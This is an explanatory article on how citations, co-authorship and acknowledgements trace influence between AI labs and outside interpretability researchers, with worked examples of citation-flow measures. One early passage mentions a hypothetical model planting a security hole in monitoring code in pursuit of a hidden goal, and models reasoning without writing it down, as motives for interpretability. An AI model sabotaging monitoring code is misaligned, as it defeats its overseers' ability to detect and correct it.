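# Citations, co-authorship and acknowledgements between AI labs and outside interpretability researchers

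## Who does interpretability research, and what records it leaves

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model produces its outputs, often by examining the model's internal workings. It is needed because engineers write the procedure by which a neural network learns from data, but the network's behaviour then depends on a huge number of numerical settings that nobody chose one by one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns and not what it learns.

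Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that looks for the internal components and computations behind a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues require researchers to work with the model's internals and to intervene on them, for instance by switching a component off, so that they can show cause and not just correlation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues say that people understand a network's decision-making when their knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or do something useful with it. Everyday usage is looser. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe count four senses of the term, one of which covers anything a particular community of researchers produces, whatever the method.

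When a language model processes text, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a recent example of interpretability research, describes a method for translating activations into English. The method trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to write a short description of an activation, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so a description scores well only if it carries information from the activation. The score runs from 0, which is no better than always guessing the average activation, to 1 for a perfect reconstruction, and the finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

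Nothing in that objective makes the descriptions readable. In some early runs the text became gibberish while the score kept rising, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries written by another model. The descriptions helped explain why early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. The descriptions also contain invented details, so the researchers read them for recurring themes and check what they find by other means.

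### Labs and outside researchers

Labs are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, that develop frontier AI models, the most capable of their day. Outside researchers are people who do interpretability research but do not work for a lab. They include academics, nonprofit staff, fellows on training programmes, people at start-ups and individuals with no affiliation. A mixed paper has at least one author from a lab and at least one outside researcher as an author.

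Labs have an immediate use for interpretability research. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes a growing need to explain misaligned behaviour and catch it during training and deployment. Lindsey expects that reading a model's answers and written reasoning, an easier way to monitor it, will work less well as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example of a model that puts a security hole into monitoring code. The right response depends on whether the model was pursuing a hidden goal or was confused, and the team hopes that examining the model's internals can help determine which. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises the more exotic concern that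 the opacity of AI systems makes it harder to judge whether they are sentient.

Many outside researchers share the safety motive but also have others, some of them older. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, academics who study language processing were publishing analyses of the inner workings of language models by 2016, four years before anyone used the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in public. Barez and colleagues, nearly all of whom work outside the labs, cite curiosity, since researchers can read and alter a network's internal states far more freely than a brain's, and the hope of learning from models, since a system trained on chess or Go may find solutions its developers never anticipated. They are also less convinced by the safety argument than lab writers tend to be, and they regard as largely untested the assumption, on which many studies rest, that understanding a model makes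 it safer.

Lab researchers and outside researchers are clearly separate on paper but harder to tell apart in practice. Fellowships, an important link between the two groups, are the hardest case. In these programmes, a junior researcher, sometimes still a university student, carries out a project with a mentor from a lab. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, analyses what single neurons can do for safety work. Shone and Dunlap both list "Anthropic" as their affiliation, but a footnote to Shone's name mentions the Anthropic Fellows Program. A fellow is an outside researcher by the definition above, so the paper is mixed if Dunlap is on Anthropic's staff. Software that reads only the affiliation line will classify it as an Anthropic-only paper.

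Start-ups cause the opposite problem. A study that sorts authors into "industry" and "academia" will group Goodfire, an interpretability company, with Google DeepMind, although Goodfire does not develop frontier models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* rebuilt a method that Anthropic had published for drawing the chain of internal steps behind an output as a graph, and tested it on a mechanism the researchers already understood. In that work, Goodfire was an outsider checking a lab's tool, even though it is a company.

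Some researchers change jobs between doing the work and publishing it. Sharkey and colleagues list Jeff Wu's affiliation as Anthropic, with a footnote explaining that Wu did the work before joining. Neither the affiliation nor the footnote shows where Wu worked before, but without the footnote, Wu's share of the paper would count as Anthropic's. Other researchers have two affiliations at once. Barez and colleagues list Belinda Li under both MIT and Anthropic.

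Li is also the only one of that paper's 27 authors with a lab affiliation. In Sharkey and colleagues, five authors list Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and about two dozen come from universities, nonprofits, start-ups and elsewhere. Both count as mixed papers, which suggests that readers can learn little about who did what from the label alone.

### Reference lists, author lists and acknowledgements

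Nobody can observe influence between researchers directly, but it leaves traces in published papers, mainly in the citations, author lists and acknowledgements.

Counting citations between lab papers and outside papers gives a picture of who draws on whom, if each citation is presumed to mean that the cited work influenced the citing paper. That presumption is often reasonable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, cite several earlier groups that had trained models to answer questions about activations, and they reuse one group's training data in their own experiments. But they also cite Chalnev, a researcher who had independently arrived at nearly the same method and whose work they discovered while preparing their manuscript. By their account, Chalnev's work did not influence their invention of the method, yet this citation counts the same as the others. Citation counts can also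 miss influence when papers omit work they should have cited, and academics have accused the newer mechanistic papers of doing this.

An author list with affiliations shows who worked together and where they say they belong, but not who influenced whom. If a professor and a lab scientist write a paper together, the idea could have come from either of them or from discussion between them. Some papers add a statement of who contributed what, which helps. Affiliations are also only as reliable as the conventions for listing them. The natural language autoencoder paper lists all 20 authors under one affiliation, Anthropic, so anyone going by the author list would call it entirely a lab paper.

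Its acknowledgements include details that the author list does not show. The authors thank the Anthropic Fellows Program and explain that Kit Fraser-Taliente was a member of it when he invented the original method. They also note that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently written a proposal for a similar design, which they called a Consistency Lens, in 2023, and that Roger later gave advice in the project's early stages.

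Acknowledgements are generally taken as evidence of help that fell short of authorship. Lab researchers can also give this help to outside researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe, neither of whom worked at a lab, thank Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for discussion and feedback. Their paper is partly a critique of the community that Olah and Nanda helped to build, so a thank-you is poor evidence of agreement. It is also hard to tell from an acknowledgement how much someone contributed, since the same acknowledgements that credit Fraser-Taliente with the invention also thank Anthropic's facilities and recruiting teams.

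### Two pictures of influence

In one common picture of the relationship between labs and outside researchers, labs set the agenda and others follow. Labs have the strongest models and the most computing power, and people pay attention to what they publish. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the mechanistic community, as when a flurry of papers followed its 2023 results with sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting activations into many features that are easier to read. Goodfire's replication fits the same pattern. Labs sometimes steer the field openly. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. In a companion post, the team wrote that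 it was excited for more of the field to do the same.

In the other picture, ideas start outside and labs scale them up. Natural language autoencoders can be read this way. A fellow invented the method, and lab staff then trained it on production Claude models, at a cost most university groups would struggle to meet. Even on Gemma-3-27B, a much smaller open model, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Sparse autoencoders also fit this picture if one looks back far enough. Barez and colleagues trace them to 1990s research on sparse coding, before today's labs existed.

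If labs set the agenda, outside papers should cite lab papers far more than lab papers cite outside ones, and outside work on a topic should cluster after a lab publishes on it. If ideas start outside, lab papers should cite outside work for their methods, and outside researchers should appear in the acknowledgements or author lists of lab projects at an early stage. Neither test is conclusive; for instance, a famous lab paper attracts citations whether or not the idea began there.

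A single method can combine work from labs and outside researchers, so it can't always be classed as one or the other. An idea can be decades old in academia and become popular only when a lab gets striking results with it, which is roughly what Saphra and Wiegreffe describe for sparse autoencoders. Other methods move back and forth. Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. An improved version, the R-lens, then appeared on the public forum LessWrong, with a different way of running the underlying calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which Kola Ayonrinde developed as leader of a project in the Anthropic Fellows Program. It keeps the R-lens improvement and also sorts activations into clusters, mostly discarding those that give poor readouts.

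It matters who does interpretability research mainly because many methods need a model's internals, and for most of the leading models only the developer has them. Outside researchers can test their ideas on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but those ideas affect Claude or Gemini only if someone at Anthropic or Google takes them up. Anthropic's staff did this when they used natural language autoencoders in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

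Whether labs use outside ideas also matters to funders. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities in the effective altruism movement have given out millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. If outside ideas regularly end up in lab audits, a grant to a university group makes the models people use somewhat safer. If labs mostly follow their own ideas, the same grant instead funds independent checks on what labs publish and training for people whom labs may later hire, which are still worth paying for. A lab can adopt an outside method without publishing anything about it, and then no reference list, author list or acknowledgement will record the use.

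## How citation flow between two groups is calculated

To compare how often lab papers and outside papers cite each other, a researcher chooses a set of papers, sorts them into groups, and collects their reference lists. The researcher then tabulates how often each group cites itself and the other, and compares these counts with what one would expect if authors had no preference for either group. Different choices at these steps can give different results from the same papers, and a few can reverse the finding.

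In a hypothetical field of 1,000 papers, labs wrote 100 and outside researchers wrote 900. If each paper cites 30 others in the field, lab papers make 3,000 references and outside papers make 27,000.

### Choosing and sorting the papers

Researchers can collect papers by venue or by keyword. In *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) collected 17,783 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, for phrases such as "language model" and "transformer", then added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

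Collecting interpretability papers from conference proceedings leaves out whatever labs publish only on their websites. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" would miss academic work that is older than the phrase. Most of the missing papers would be from outside researchers, so labs would look more important than they were.

Studies usually sort papers by their authors' affiliations. Zhao and colleagues call a paper academic if all its authors work at universities or research hospitals, and industry if they all work at companies. Papers with both kinds of author form a separate "cooperation" group. The study leaves out nonprofits, government bodies and research facilities, which account for about a tenth of the affiliations in its data. That is acceptable for natural language processing, but nonprofits are too important in interpretability research to leave out.

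Papers can be grouped by funder instead of by author affiliation. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, sorted papers by the funders named in their acknowledgements, so a university paper with a Google grant went into the industry-funded group. Their figures therefore describe company-funded papers and can't be used as figures for papers by company researchers.

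The reference lists come from a database, and the researcher keeps only references to papers that can be put in a group, which can discard most of the data. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) started with 23 million citations and kept 752,742, about 3%, partly because the analysis required the authors' countries and probable genders. A study of labs needs less information about each author, but the researcher still has to decide which cited papers belong to the field. An interpretability paper may cite PyTorch, a programming library that Meta created, without drawing on any interpretability research at Meta. The example of the invented field avoids this problem by including only references to papers in that field.

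### The two-by-two table

| Citing papers | References to lab papers | References to outside papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab (100 papers) | 1,200 (40%) | 1,800 (60%) | 3,000 |
| Outside (900 papers) | 8,100 (30%) | 18,900 (70%) | 27,000 |
| All | 9,300 (31%) | 20,700 (69%) | 30,000 |

Outside papers cite lab papers 8,100 times, and lab papers cite outside papers 1,800 times. But these are raw counts, and outside researchers wrote nine times as many papers, so their papers contain nine times as many references in total.

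The percentages in the table are reference shares, meaning the percentage of one group's references that cite work by a given group. Labs send 60% of their references to outside researchers, who send only 30% of theirs to labs. A reader who saw only the raw counts would conclude that influence runs mainly from labs to outside researchers, but the reference shares alone might lead to the opposite conclusion.

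Influence runs in the opposite direction to citation, so it is easy to get backwards. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, measure knowledge flowing "from industry to academia" by the share of industry's references that go to academic papers. On the usual reading, that share measures what industry takes from academia.

The same count gives a different percentage depending on whether one reads the table by row or by column. The 1,200 references from lab papers to lab papers are 40% of the references labs make, but only 13% of the 9,300 citations labs receive. Baccini and Petrovich (2023) draw this distinction for countries in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*. The share of a group's references that go to its own papers indicates how much it builds on its earlier work. The share of its citations that come from its own papers indicates how much of its academic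 impact it produces itself, and depends partly on how often everyone else cites the group. The 40% is therefore the relevant figure for the claim that labs ignore outside work, while the claim that labs owe their standing to citing one another should be judged by the 13%, which gives it little support.

Pooling all the references also gives long papers more weight. A survey with 300 references counts as much as ten ordinary papers. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) defines the share for each paper separately, and averaging those shares would weight every paper equally. In the invented field, both methods give the same result because every reference list has the same length.

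### Comparing with the share of papers

Whether 40% or 30% is high depends on how much lab work there is to cite. A group's expected share is the share of references it would receive if citations were proportional to its share of the available papers. Labs wrote 10% of the papers, so their expected share is 10%, whichever group is citing. Labs send 40% of their references to lab papers, four times the expected share, and outside researchers send 30%, three times the expected share, so both groups over-cite labs. Labs send 60% of their references to outside work but still under-cite it, because its expected share is 90%.

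Gnewuch and Ruas turned this comparison into a formula, the Citation Preference Ratio:

Citation Preference Ratio = citations the group received ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)

Lab papers received 9,300 of the 30,000 citations. Labs published 10% of the papers, so their expected number is 3,000 and their ratio of received to expected citations is 3.1. Outside papers received 20,700 citations against an expected 27,000, a ratio of 0.77. A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of citations equals its share of papers.

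The ratio pools citations from everyone, so it doesn't show who cites whom. The labs' ratio of 3.1 is a weighted average of the fourfold preference among labs and the threefold preference among outside researchers. It is close to 3 because outside researchers make nine-tenths of the references. It would stay the same if one group's preference rose and the other's fell by the right amounts.

A second difficulty is that large groups can't score high. Baccini and Petrovich explain this for an equivalent ratio between countries. A country that publishes a third of the world's papers can never score above 3, but one that publishes 3.3% can reach 30. In the invented field, the labs can score up to 10, but the outside group can't score above 1.11, even if every author in the field stopped citing labs. The scores of 3.1 and 0.77 are therefore not on the same scale.

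Baccini and Petrovich also describe an odds ratio, which has no ceiling. It divides the odds that a citation goes to a group by the odds that a paper comes from that group. For labs this is (31 ÷ 69) ÷ (10 ÷ 90), or about 4.0, and for outside work it is the inverse, about 0.25. But the odds ratio swings widely when a group's share of citations nears 100%, and is infinite at 100%.

### Comparing with other groups

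Another baseline ignores the number of papers and asks whether one group cites a target more than other groups do. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, devised such a measure to compare 23 academic fields, and called it outgoing relative citational prominence:

Outgoing relative citational prominence = the group's reference share to the target − the average of all groups' reference shares to the target

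The average includes the group being scored and gives every group equal weight, however many papers it wrote. Of the references in labs' papers, 40% go to labs, compared with 30% for outside researchers, so the average is 35%. Subtracting that average gives labs a score of +5 percentage points for citing labs and outside researchers a score of −5.

Outside researchers cite labs at three times the expected share, but the score is negative because labs cite labs even more. Wahle and colleagues found a similar contrast in natural language processing. Psychology is the third most cited field outside computer science in that literature, but its score is −5.0 because other fields cite psychology much more.

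With only two groups, the score is half the difference between their shares, so a score of 5 means a gap of 10 percentage points. The score also depends on which groups the researcher includes. If a third group sent 50% of its references to labs, the average would rise to 40% and the labs' score would fall to zero, even though the labs' own references had not changed. Gnewuch and Ruas, who adopted the measure, compared three groups: papers with industry funding, papers with other funding and papers with none. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from a two-group table.

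Reporting only one of these measures can mislead. The Citation Preference Ratio helps show whether lab papers get more attention than their numbers would predict, while outgoing relative citational prominence helps show whether labs are more inward-looking than others. For examining who follows whom, the plain reference shares beside the paper shares are more useful than either summary number, because readers can see how both groups cite.

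### Papers with both lab and outside authors

So far, the 100 lab papers have been those with at least one lab author. Suppose 60 of them have only lab authors and 40 are mixed. In 10 of the mixed papers, the first author works at a lab. Lab staff make up half of each mixed paper's authors.

If a researcher assigns each mixed paper to its lead institution, taken here as the first author's, 30 of the 40 mixed papers move to the outside group. Deng and colleagues sort papers this way, assigning each to the country of its first author's first listed institution. Fractional counting instead credits each institution with a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. Strauss and colleagues use this method, so a company with two of a paper's four authors gets half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the 40 mixed papers add 20 papers to each group.

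The references have to be divided too. Of the 1,200 references from lab papers to lab papers, suppose that:

- 640 connect two lab-only papers, and count in full;
- 400 connect a lab-only paper with a mixed one, half of them in each direction, and count half, which makes 200;
- 160 connect two mixed papers, and count a quarter (half for the citing paper times half for the cited one), which makes 40.

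Fractional counting leaves 880 references from labs to labs. It also reduces the labs' total to 2,400, because the mixed papers' 1,200 references count half, so 36.7% of the labs' references go to labs. If 2,400 of the outside group's 8,100 references to labs go to mixed papers, and the mixed papers with lab first authors are typical of the rest, the three rules give the following results.

| Rule for mixed papers | Lab papers | Labs' references to labs | Outside references to labs | Labs' Citation Preference Ratio |
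|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lab author | 100 | 1,200 of 3,000 (40.0%) | 8,100 of 27,000 (30.0%) | 3.1 |
| Lead institution | 70 | 750 of 2,100 (35.7%) | 6,480 of 27,900 (23.2%) | 3.4 |
| Fractional counting | 80 | 880 of 2,400 (36.7%) | 7,040 of 27,600 (25.5%) | 3.3 |

Under a stricter rule for which papers count as lab work, outside researchers appear to rely on labs much less, because many of the papers they cite no longer count. The labs' Citation Preference Ratio still rises, because the number of lab papers falls by a larger proportion than the number of citations to them.

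A fourth option, full counting, gives every group on the author list a whole credit. The 40 mixed papers would then count as both lab and outside papers, and the field would seem to contain 1,040 papers. The review *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) covers many more variants and notes that many studies don't explicitly justify the one they use, although changing the method can reorder a ranking of institutions. Full counting also lets a few papers with very long author lists dominate a study's results. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (2016) gives an example in which a few such papers made national borders seem to matter little in university collaborations, while fractional counting of the same data suggested that they mattered a great deal.

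*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) suggests that full counting may measure participation and fractional counting contribution. Critics of fractional counting object that co-authors rarely contribute equally. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) responds that this objection also applies to full counting, which gives every co-author the same weight too.

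The choice of rule affects well-known interpretability papers. If one lab author is enough to make a paper a lab paper, *Understanding AI from the Inside* is one, although Belinda Li is the only lab author among 27. Fractional counting gives Anthropic one twenty-seventh of the paper, or half that if Li's credit is split with MIT, and the lead-institution rule gives Anthropic nothing. The lead-institution rule is ambiguous for fellowship papers, where the first author may be a fellow and the last a mentor from the lab. Whether such a paper counts as outside or lab work depends on whether the researcher treats the first or last author's institution as the lead.

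Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, keep mixed papers as a third group and divide it by the affiliations of the first and last authors. Mixed papers with industry researchers in both positions had a citation impact similar to that of pure industry papers, which is some support for classifying mixed papers by their first and last authors. For a field as collaborative as interpretability, a three-by-three table seems the best starting point, because it keeps the mixed papers separate and still lets anyone who prefers a single rule work out the two-by-two table.

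### Matching papers by date and topic

The 10% expected share assumes that every author could have cited every paper, including papers that didn't exist yet when the author was writing. Suppose that by the end of 2023 the invented field had 400 papers, 20 of them from labs. For someone writing in January 2024, the expected share for labs was 5%. A reference list with 10% lab papers therefore had twice the expected share, though it would look exactly average against the 10% figure.

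Other differences between papers can also make one group look over-cited. *The extent and drivers of gender imbalance in neuroscience reference lists* (Dworkin, Linn and colleagues, 2020) studied whether neuroscientists cite men too often. Papers with men as both first and last authors received 61.7% of the citations but made up 55.3% of the earlier papers that could have been cited, so they appeared to be over-cited by 11.6%. The researchers then compared each cited paper only with papers matched on date, journal, number of authors, seniority of the lead authors and whether the paper was a review. The expected share rose to 58.6%, and the over-citation fell by more than half, to 5.2%.

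Topic probably matters even more for labs and outside researchers, because the two groups work on different mixes of topics. *Do Network Mechanisms in Science Vary Across Research Topics?* (2026), a study of cancer research, found a strong preference for citing papers on one's own topic. It concluded that models of citation need to control for such regularities, even obvious ones.

Matching papers by topic can change which group seems more biased towards labs. Suppose 200 of the invented field's 1,000 papers are about sparse autoencoders, and labs wrote 60 of those and 40 of the other 800. Labs then have 30% of the papers on sparse autoencoders and 5% of the rest. If everyone cited only papers on their own topic and had no preference for labs, lab papers would send 20% of their references to labs and outside papers would send 8.9%. Compared with these baselines, labs cite labs 2 times as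 often as expected and outside researchers cite them 3.4 times as often, whereas labs had seemed the more biased group before matching.

Matching on topic can hide part of a lab's influence, though. Anthropic, for example, influenced outsiders partly by getting them to work on sparse autoencoders, and a comparison limited to papers on that topic leaves this influence out. It makes sense to report the figures with and without matching and to treat the difference as a finding, since it shows how much of the citation flow is associated with the choice of topic.

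### Removing self-citations

Authors often cite their own earlier papers, usually because they are continuing the same work. According to *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023), estimates of self-citation range from 10% to 40%, depending on the field. These references reveal little about influence between groups. Suppose that a fifth of each group's references in the invented field are self-citations, all to papers from the same group. Without them, labs send 600 of 2,400 references to labs, or 25%, and outside researchers send 8,100 of 21,600, or 37.5%. Labs cite lab work at a higher rate than outside researchers do only when self-citations are counted.

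Some self-citations count as citations between the groups. If a researcher moves from a university to Anthropic and then cites their own thesis, that adds one reference to the lab-to-outside count, even though the thesis has not influenced anyone new.

Studies define self-citation differently. Dworkin and colleagues remove a reference only if a first or last author of the citing paper was also a first or last author of the cited one. They found that broader definitions made little or no difference. Nakajima and colleagues remove a reference if the two papers share any author. They also remove it if the cited paper has an author who has previously written with the citing paper's first or last author. Removing papers by the same authors is easy to justify, but removing papers by former collaborators would be a poor choice for interpretability. Fellows and their lab mentors write papers together,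 and when a fellow later cites the mentor's other work, that is the kind of influence a researcher would want to count.

### Handling a few hugely cited papers

Citations are very unevenly spread, so a group's total may depend on a few papers. *Model-based evaluation of scientific impact indicators* (2016) warns that one or a few very highly cited publications can make averages fail. In the data that Strauss and colleagues used, OpenAI had 17,709 citations. One paper by OpenAI authors, with about 13,000 citations, seems to have been missing, apart from an earlier version with no citations recorded. Including it would have raised the total by nearly three-quarters.

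Suppose that in the invented field, 600 of the 900 outside papers each cite the same three lab papers. Those citations make up 1,800 of the 8,100 references from outsiders to labs. Without them, the share of outsiders' references that go to labs falls from 30% to 25%. This drop is modest, but it would be much larger if labs had only a few well-known papers and the rest were rarely read.

Error bars don't necessarily reveal that a result depends on a few papers. Dworkin and colleagues estimate uncertainty by randomly sampling citing papers and keeping each reference list whole, because the references in one list are not independent. This handles unusual reference lists well. But nearly every random sample of the outside papers would include hundreds that cite the three famous lab papers, so the error bars would be narrow even though the result depended on those three. A simple check is to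 leave out the most cited papers and recalculate.

A more thorough baseline accounts for how often each paper is cited. Deng and colleagues used one to test whether Chinese researchers cite Chinese work unusually often or simply have a lot of it to cite. They shuffled the links between papers at random ten times, keeping the publication years and each paper's number of references and citations the same. They then averaged the shuffled networks to get the expected share of Chinese researchers' references that would go to Chinese papers. The actual share had risen over the past decade, but its ratio to the expected share had declined.

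If we ignore publication years, shuffling the invented field's references would send about 31% of each group's references to labs, because labs receive 31% of all citations. Labs would be expected to cite labs 930 times and actually do so 1,200 times, a ratio of 1.29. Outside researchers would be expected to cite labs 8,370 times and actually do so 8,100 times, a ratio of 0.97. With this baseline, the threefold over-citation of labs by outsiders disappears, leaving only a mild tendency for labs to cite one another.

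The two baselines give such different results because shuffling adjusts for the popularity of lab papers and paper shares do not. Shuffling alone would be a mistake for testing whether labs set the agenda, because the popularity of lab papers is a large part of that claim. It is the better choice for testing whether each group favours its own work, given how much attention that work gets from everybody. Nakajima and colleagues use a family of random models that all hold the length of each reference list fixed. Some also hold fixed the uneven spread of citations, the tendency of papers to cite similar papers, or both.

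## Citation studies of interpretability research as a field

No published study appears to have counted how often lab papers and outside papers on interpretability cite each other. Researchers have instead measured how interpretability papers are cited by other AI papers. In the most detailed of these studies, *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues tested the common criticism that interpretability research rarely helps build better language systems and so has little effect on the rest of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They built a citation graph, surveyed 138 people who work in NLP, and sorted 556 papers by hand.

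Their category, "interpretability and analysis", covers any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP models behave or work inside. It includes tests of where a model fails as well as studies of its components, and mechanistic interpretability is a small part of it.

### How the graph was built

Mosbach and colleagues started from the 9,248 papers that appeared between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main NLP conferences. They used Semantic Scholar, a free database of research papers, to collect every paper that cites or is cited by one of these. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. Each citation involves at least one of the ACL or EMNLP papers, so the graph omits citations between two papers from machine-learning conferences, even when it contains both papers.

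ACL and EMNLP sort their papers into subject tracks, and since 2020 both have had one for interpretability and analysis. That track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that ran throughout that period. Its 477 papers are about 7% of those with a known track. The other 176,000 or so papers in the citation graph came from elsewhere and had no track, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict one from the title and abstract.

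The classifier's F1 score was 0.61 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of papers placed in a track that belong there, with recall, the share of a track's papers that the classifier finds. Mosbach and colleagues consider 0.61 reasonable because many papers would suit more than one track. They also tested how well the classifier identifies interpretability papers. It recognised 82 of 105 papers (78.1%) that survey respondents had named as interpretability work, and it agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 488 of 556 papers (87.8%).

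The classifier's 87.8% accuracy overstates how well it finds interpretability papers. On the hand-sorted papers, its precision was 1.0 but its recall was only 0.42, so all 68 errors were interpretability papers that it had put in other categories. Mosbach and colleagues argue that missing papers makes their positive results conservative. That is fair for some of the results, but not for those on who cites interpretability research. When the classifier misses an interpretability paper that cites another one, the citation counts as coming from outside the field.

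### How much attention interpretability papers get

To keep a few famous papers from deciding the result, the researchers used the citation success index, which compares papers in pairs:

Citation success index of A against B = the probability that a random paper from A has more citations than a random paper from B

Suppose group A has three papers with 0, 5 and 40 citations, and group B has three with 1, 4 and 6. A's paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairings, so A's index is 56%. A's average is about four times B's, but nearly all of A's average comes from one paper. If that paper had 4,000 citations instead of 40, the index would still be 56%.

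Mosbach and colleagues compared papers published in the same year so that older papers had no advantage. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than interpretability that year. These advantages are modest, since 50% means no difference. The index would also work for comparing lab papers with outside papers.

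The second measure, betweenness centrality, is based on the shortest chain of citations linking each pair of papers. A paper's score is the share of these chains that run through it, so papers that connect otherwise distant parts of the literature score highly. Among ACL and EMNLP papers since 2020, the median interpretability paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the large language models track at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. Some tracks had a median of zero.

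Betweenness partly reflects popularity, since a heavily cited paper has more chains running through it. The two had a correlation of 0.328 in this graph, against 0.509 in an earlier study of the measure, so betweenness does add some information beyond popularity. But high betweenness is weaker evidence of influence than the word "central" suggests. A paper on translation and a paper on dialogue may both cite the same analysis of a popular model in their introductions. The analysis then lies on the shortest chain between them, although neither group of authors learned anything from the other.

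### Who cites them

According to the classifier's labels, most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects. Because the classifier missed some papers, Mosbach and colleagues' figure for ACL and EMNLP papers alone, whose tracks they knew, is more trustworthy. Those papers cited interpretability papers 2,283 times, and 846 of the citations (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers, so nearly two-thirds came from outside the subfield.

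Other tracks published about 93% of the papers, though, so they supplied less than their proportional share of these citations, while interpretability papers supplied roughly five times theirs. The researchers ranked tracks by how many of their citations came from within the track, and interpretability was near the middle.

The other tracks also differed. In the large language models track, 11.2% of references were to interpretability papers, above the expected share of about 7%, which ignores publication dates. In papers on sentiment analysis, which classifies opinions in text, the share was only 1.3%.

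### What the citing papers took from them

Semantic Scholar labels citations by apparent purpose (background, use of a method, or comparison of results) and flags some as "highly influential". A machine-learning model assigns this flag using clues such as how often the citing paper mentions the earlier work, so it is an estimate of dependence, not something the authors declared.

Mosbach and colleagues took the ten most cited interpretability papers and gathered 456 papers from other subfields that had a highly influential citation to at least one of them. Two of the researchers noted each paper's themes from its title and abstract. Over 33% of the papers proposed a new method. Some of these methods were ways of giving a model worked examples in its prompt, and built on an analysis of why such examples help. Others aimed to reduce bias, and built on datasets that measure stereotyping.

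This is decent evidence against the claim that interpretability work never leads to better systems, with two reservations. A stereotype dataset tests a model's outputs but doesn't show how the model produced them, so part of the result concerns evaluation more than interpretability. Also, the 68 papers that the classifier missed were all among these 456 or among the 50 most cited papers on other subjects. In the worst case, where all 68 were among the 456 and proposed a method, about a fifth of the remaining papers would still have proposed one.

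Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most cited papers on subjects other than interpretability, which mostly introduced popular models, methods and datasets. Of the 50, 22 had a highly influential citation to at least one interpretability paper and 28 had none. The researchers conclude that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. The count is more ambiguous, because they do not report how many of the 50 drew heavily on other subfields, such as machine translation, and 22 might be high for a subfield of this size.

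The study's labels for why papers were cited support its conclusion better. Other papers most often cited the leading interpretability papers as background, and the leading papers on other subjects for their methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva from the original study co-wrote, describes the impact found in 2024 as mainly conceptual and says that most citations do not credit interpretability with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The claim about credit goes a little further than the original study, which did not count such credits. The 2026 paper also reports that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

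### What researchers report about their own work

The survey by Mosbach and colleagues can detect influence that does not appear in reference lists. They ran it from March to June 2024 and advertised it through their own networks, social media and NLP mailing lists. Of the 138 respondents, 61% did not work on interpretability. Respondents could choose several ways in which interpretability research affected their work.

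| Effect of interpretability research | Respondents who work on it | Respondents who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them new research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine people said it had no effect on their work. People with no interest in interpretability probably ignored the survey, so the true proportion who would say this is likely higher. But the 60% in the top row is still striking, because an idea someone got from a paper may lead to no citation, or to one that looks like any other background reference.

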